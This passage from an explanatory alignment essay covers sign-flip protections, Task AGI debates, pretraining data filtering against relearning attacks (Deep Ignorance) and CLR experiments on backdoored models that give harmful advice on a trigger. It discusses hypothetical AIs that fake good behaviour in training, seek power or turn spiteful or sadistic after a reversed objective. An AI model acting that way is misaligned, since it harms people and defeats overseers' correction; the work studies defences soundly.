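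Builders can prevent this with a cutoff that counts every state as exactly 0 if its probability of being bad exceeds 50%. To make the AI seek the worst outcome, an error would then have to remove the cutoff as well as reverse the sign. That takes two faults, provided that one mistake can't cause both.

Yudkowsky's wording is stronger than this. He writes that the AI "just doesn't contain the information needed" to work out which states people consider worse than death, which would limit its knowledge as well as its goals. Arbital describes a kind of Task AGI that comes close to this, with a very limited model of human minds but a great understanding of material things, perhaps enough to invent nanotechnology.

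Keeping an AI ignorant of one subject is difficult. Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* asks how to build an AI that never knows what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. Under a simple ban, the AI might build something that technically isn't a model of the basement but plays the same role, because this improves its other predictions. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that such bans are generally "metastable", lasting until the AI finds it has to undo them to do its job. The proposal can still help with a sign flip without complete ignorance, as long as the AI's goals don't depend on the knowledge.

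### The case for learning what people value

Yudkowsky's advice not to give an early Task AGI the goal of learning all human values conflicts with a long line of proposals whose central aim is for an AI to learn those values. The most ambitious is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's own earlier idea of an AI (a "Sovereign" in Arbital's terms) that does what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

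In a discussion under Arbital's page on Task AGI, a participant whom another calls Paul, probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defends a less ambitious kind of learning. He favours an AI that predicts what short-term instructions its users would give, consults them occasionally, and otherwise acts on its predictions. Paul argues that an AI that must ask people about every medium-term decision will soon be impractical, because people would need AI advice to make those decisions and the advising systems would need decisions from people too. The demand for human effort could therefore grow exponentially.

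Paul also doubts that a Task AGI can avoid making predictions about people, because to avoid doing harm it has to anticipate what its users would consider harmful. He expects most mistakes in these predictions to be mild. An AI that misjudges its user may do something the user doesn't quite want, but it would have to predict very badly to expect an instruction that would get the user killed.

The other participant replies that "avoid unnecessary effects and tell me about the large ones" is probably much easier to specify than the whole of human value, though still hard. They think there is a more than 50% chance that a Sovereign is a lot harder to build. They also worry that an AI searching for plans its user would approve will find one that kills the user, who approves it by mistake. Paul thinks this misses the point, because he is comparing two AIs that differ only in whether they ask for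 instructions or predict them.

Neither discusses the possibility of a reversed objective, which is another reason to care what the AI learns. Paul suggests a classifier that flags instructions to which a person would have at least a 1% chance of objecting vigorously. If it answers only yes or no, it works much like the single label, because a reversed AI gains nothing by choosing the most objectionable instruction over any other flagged one. If it predicts how strongly people would object, a reversed AI will look for the instruction they would hate most. Hyperexistential separation therefore allows an AI to learn a lot about what people want, as long as its goals don't include a full ranking of the outcomes they dread.

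### Choosing between extinction and something worse

The lowest part of V is useful when the AI works properly. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, a reader points out that an AI without this part "won't care" if it ever has to choose between an existential catastrophe and a hyperexistential one. The reader thinks the same flaw affects individuals. If someone severely ill begs for death, the AI will refuse, because there is some chance that the person will enjoy life again.

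When chance is involved, the problem is worse than indifference. Suppose an AI controlling 100 units of resources has two options left. One is certain extinction, and the other has a 99% chance of turning everything into torment and a 1% chance of flourishing.

| Option | Score with the single label | Score under V |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction | 0 | 0 |
| 99% torment, 1% flourishing | 1 | −989 |

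The AI takes the gamble, since any chance of an approved state is better than none. Armstrong's function with two excellent outcomes has the same flaw, because it doesn't distinguish between the bad outcomes.

After a sign flip, an AI with V produces an outcome of −1,000, while one with the single label can produce extinction at 0. In the forced choice, an AI with V accepts extinction at 0, while one with the single label ends up at −989 on average. If we ignore the chance that both happen, the single label is better roughly when a sign flip is more likely than a forced choice of this kind. The reader who raised the objection also writes that its importance depends on how likely the AI is to face such a choice.

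Yudkowsky recommends the design only for an early-generation Task AGI, which answers much of the objection. An AI that paints cars or designs a drug will rarely have to choose between extinction and torment. If it meets a patient who wants to die, it can describe the situation to its operators and leave the decision to the patient, the doctors and the law. Operators could also approve a particular effect, such as a painless death for a patient who has asked for one. The AI would then be carrying out people's judgement and wouldn't need a rule for when life is worse than death.

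The answer is weaker for an AI that does something pivotal, because such an AI might have to deal with rival AIs or extortionists. A forced choice seems most likely in these situations, and there may be no time to consult anyone. Arbital notes that Yudkowsky advises people to think about Sovereigns first and list all the problems, because those who start with Task AGI may overlook some. A Sovereign can't avoid the problem of choosing between two terrible outcomes, and a Task AGI might still face it.

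Keeping an AI limited is also hard. Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains that limits are appealing because a system with bounded tasks may need only bounded powers. But more power helps with almost any goal, so builders would have to suppress the incentive to seek it in many places. Withholding a single ability may also fail, because a system can often derive abilities in one area from a more general design.

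Operators of a Task AGI also face a temptation to misuse it, which Arbital calls a moral hazard. They have an extremely powerful system that does what they approve for as long as it runs, whereas the makers of a Sovereign could misuse their position mainly during development. An AI that doesn't know which effects people dread most can't object when its operators approve one.

### Whether an omission survives later training

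Today's language models don't fit the design. They learn from a wide range of human writing, including history, horror fiction and accounts of torture, so they know a great deal about what people dread before anyone trains them to be useful. Developers could leave some of that text out of the training data, but this would keep a model far from dangerous behaviour only if the model didn't pick up the missing knowledge later.

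O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filter, they made a list of terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology and removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage.

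The researchers measured the result with harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows (always choosing the longest answer got 46% right on the original test), so they dropped questions that other models could answer without reading them. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version that never showed them the options side by side. These models lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

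The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier safeguards typically fail within several hundred steps.

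The number of steps is a rough measure of distance in design space, and one of the few that anyone has taken. However, it measures distance under deliberate attack, while Yudkowsky is concerned with accidents. A second test, in which the researchers continued training on ordinary Wikipedia text without trying to restore anything, comes closer to an accident. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

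Filtering has clear limits even here. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage as well as an unfiltered model could. Adding circuit breaking helped, but every defence failed when further training was combined with such passages. They also say that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They think collecting good training data may be the larger obstacle for an attacker.

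O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on documents with false information about dangerous biology, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This backfired slightly, often raising the models' scores. They suspect text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, even though its facts were wrong.

The result probably doesn't carry over to the knowledge that hyperexistential separation is about. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training text, from propensities such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Filtering worked for the biology, but in other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model may need to understand bad behaviour in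 order to avoid it. Filtering therefore seems weakest against propensities, which include a tendency to be cruel. Knowledge of what people fear most also runs through ordinary writing rather than a few thousand specialised documents, so a filter that removed it would have to remove much of what a model needs to deal with people at all.

### Training a model to fail less badly

Developers who can't remove the knowledge might still influence what a model does if its training goes wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which has done much of the work on surrogate goals, has studied this. In his talk *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025), CLR researcher Julian Stastny assumed that some AIs will be misaligned despite everyone's efforts and asked whether developers can at least make them less dangerous, for instance by ensuring that they have no spiteful or sadistic goals.

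Developers who can change a misaligned model's goals may still be unable to align it, and Stastny gives several reasons why a partial change might be easier. A model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later may not have settled on exactly what that goal is, so training could shift it. The parts of the model that produce good behaviour probably overlap with the parts that would produce bad behaviour, so training that changes one may change the other. Some goals are also compatible. For example, a model that wants paperclips could make red ones for someone who likes red things.

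An early experiment showed that such an influence is possible. Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to write "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a secret trigger appeared, and then trained it to answer ordinary requests, without the trigger, in lowercase. In one version, the trigger still worked afterwards, but the model wrote about half of its responses to it in lowercase, which it had never done before.

The main experiment used more serious behaviour. The researchers trained three models, with about 8, 22 and 32 billion parameters, to give harmful advice when they saw a trigger and to refuse otherwise. They then trained the models further without the trigger, ranking refusals above useless answers and useless answers above harmful ones. They also trained the models to keep answering harmless requests well.

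Before this training, a judge model rated the triggered answers about 7.5 out of 10 for harmful usefulness. Standard safety training, which taught the models only to prefer refusing, barely changed that score. Training the models to fall back on a useless answer made the most harmful responses much rarer, though some remained. It also made them rarer when the models were tested with several known tricks for getting models to break their rules.

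Stastny was cautious about what caused the improvement. Ryan Greenblatt suggested replacing the useless answers with refusals in German, which worked surprisingly well at first, apparently because unexpected training text can disrupt a hidden trigger whatever it contains. When the researchers used more natural refusals instead, the useless answers had the larger effect. The training also made the models somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests, though usually without giving useful information. Stastny said AI companies should test the method thoroughly before adopting it.

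The experiment tested harmful advice, not spite. The models' misbehaviour was also artificial, introduced by the researchers. Stastny named spite between several interacting AIs as a possible next step but had no plans to pursue it. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) supports the general approach. It reports that training can steer a model so that successful attacks produce answers that look harmful but have little practical value.

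Yudkowsky's single label removes the distinctions between bad outcomes so that a reversed AI can't seek the worst one, whereas Stastny's Plan B adds a distinction so that a model that fails will prefer the milder failure. An AI trained to rank extinction above torment would choose correctly if forced to pick between them, but reversing that ranking would make torment its favourite. A clean reversal seems unlikely in a language model with no explicit objective after training has finished, which makes Plan B's risk easier to accept. The risk is greater if someone reverses the preferences during training, as happened with GPT-2.

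CLR has since concentrated on the characters, or personas, that models adopt. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) calls malicious personas an especially worrying failure from the standpoint of s-risk. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which CLR researchers led, describes a method that adds an instruction to training examples asking the model for the unwanted trait, rather than leaving the trait out. When tested without the instruction, the model showed the trait much less than a model trained on the unmodified examples. In a simple case where every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, an instruction asking for one habit could suppress it without suppressing the other.

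CLR also reported unpublished research on whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful. One player's gain in these games is always another's loss, so a model could learn to value other players' losses from the rewards alone, even if every description of cruelty were removed from its training text.
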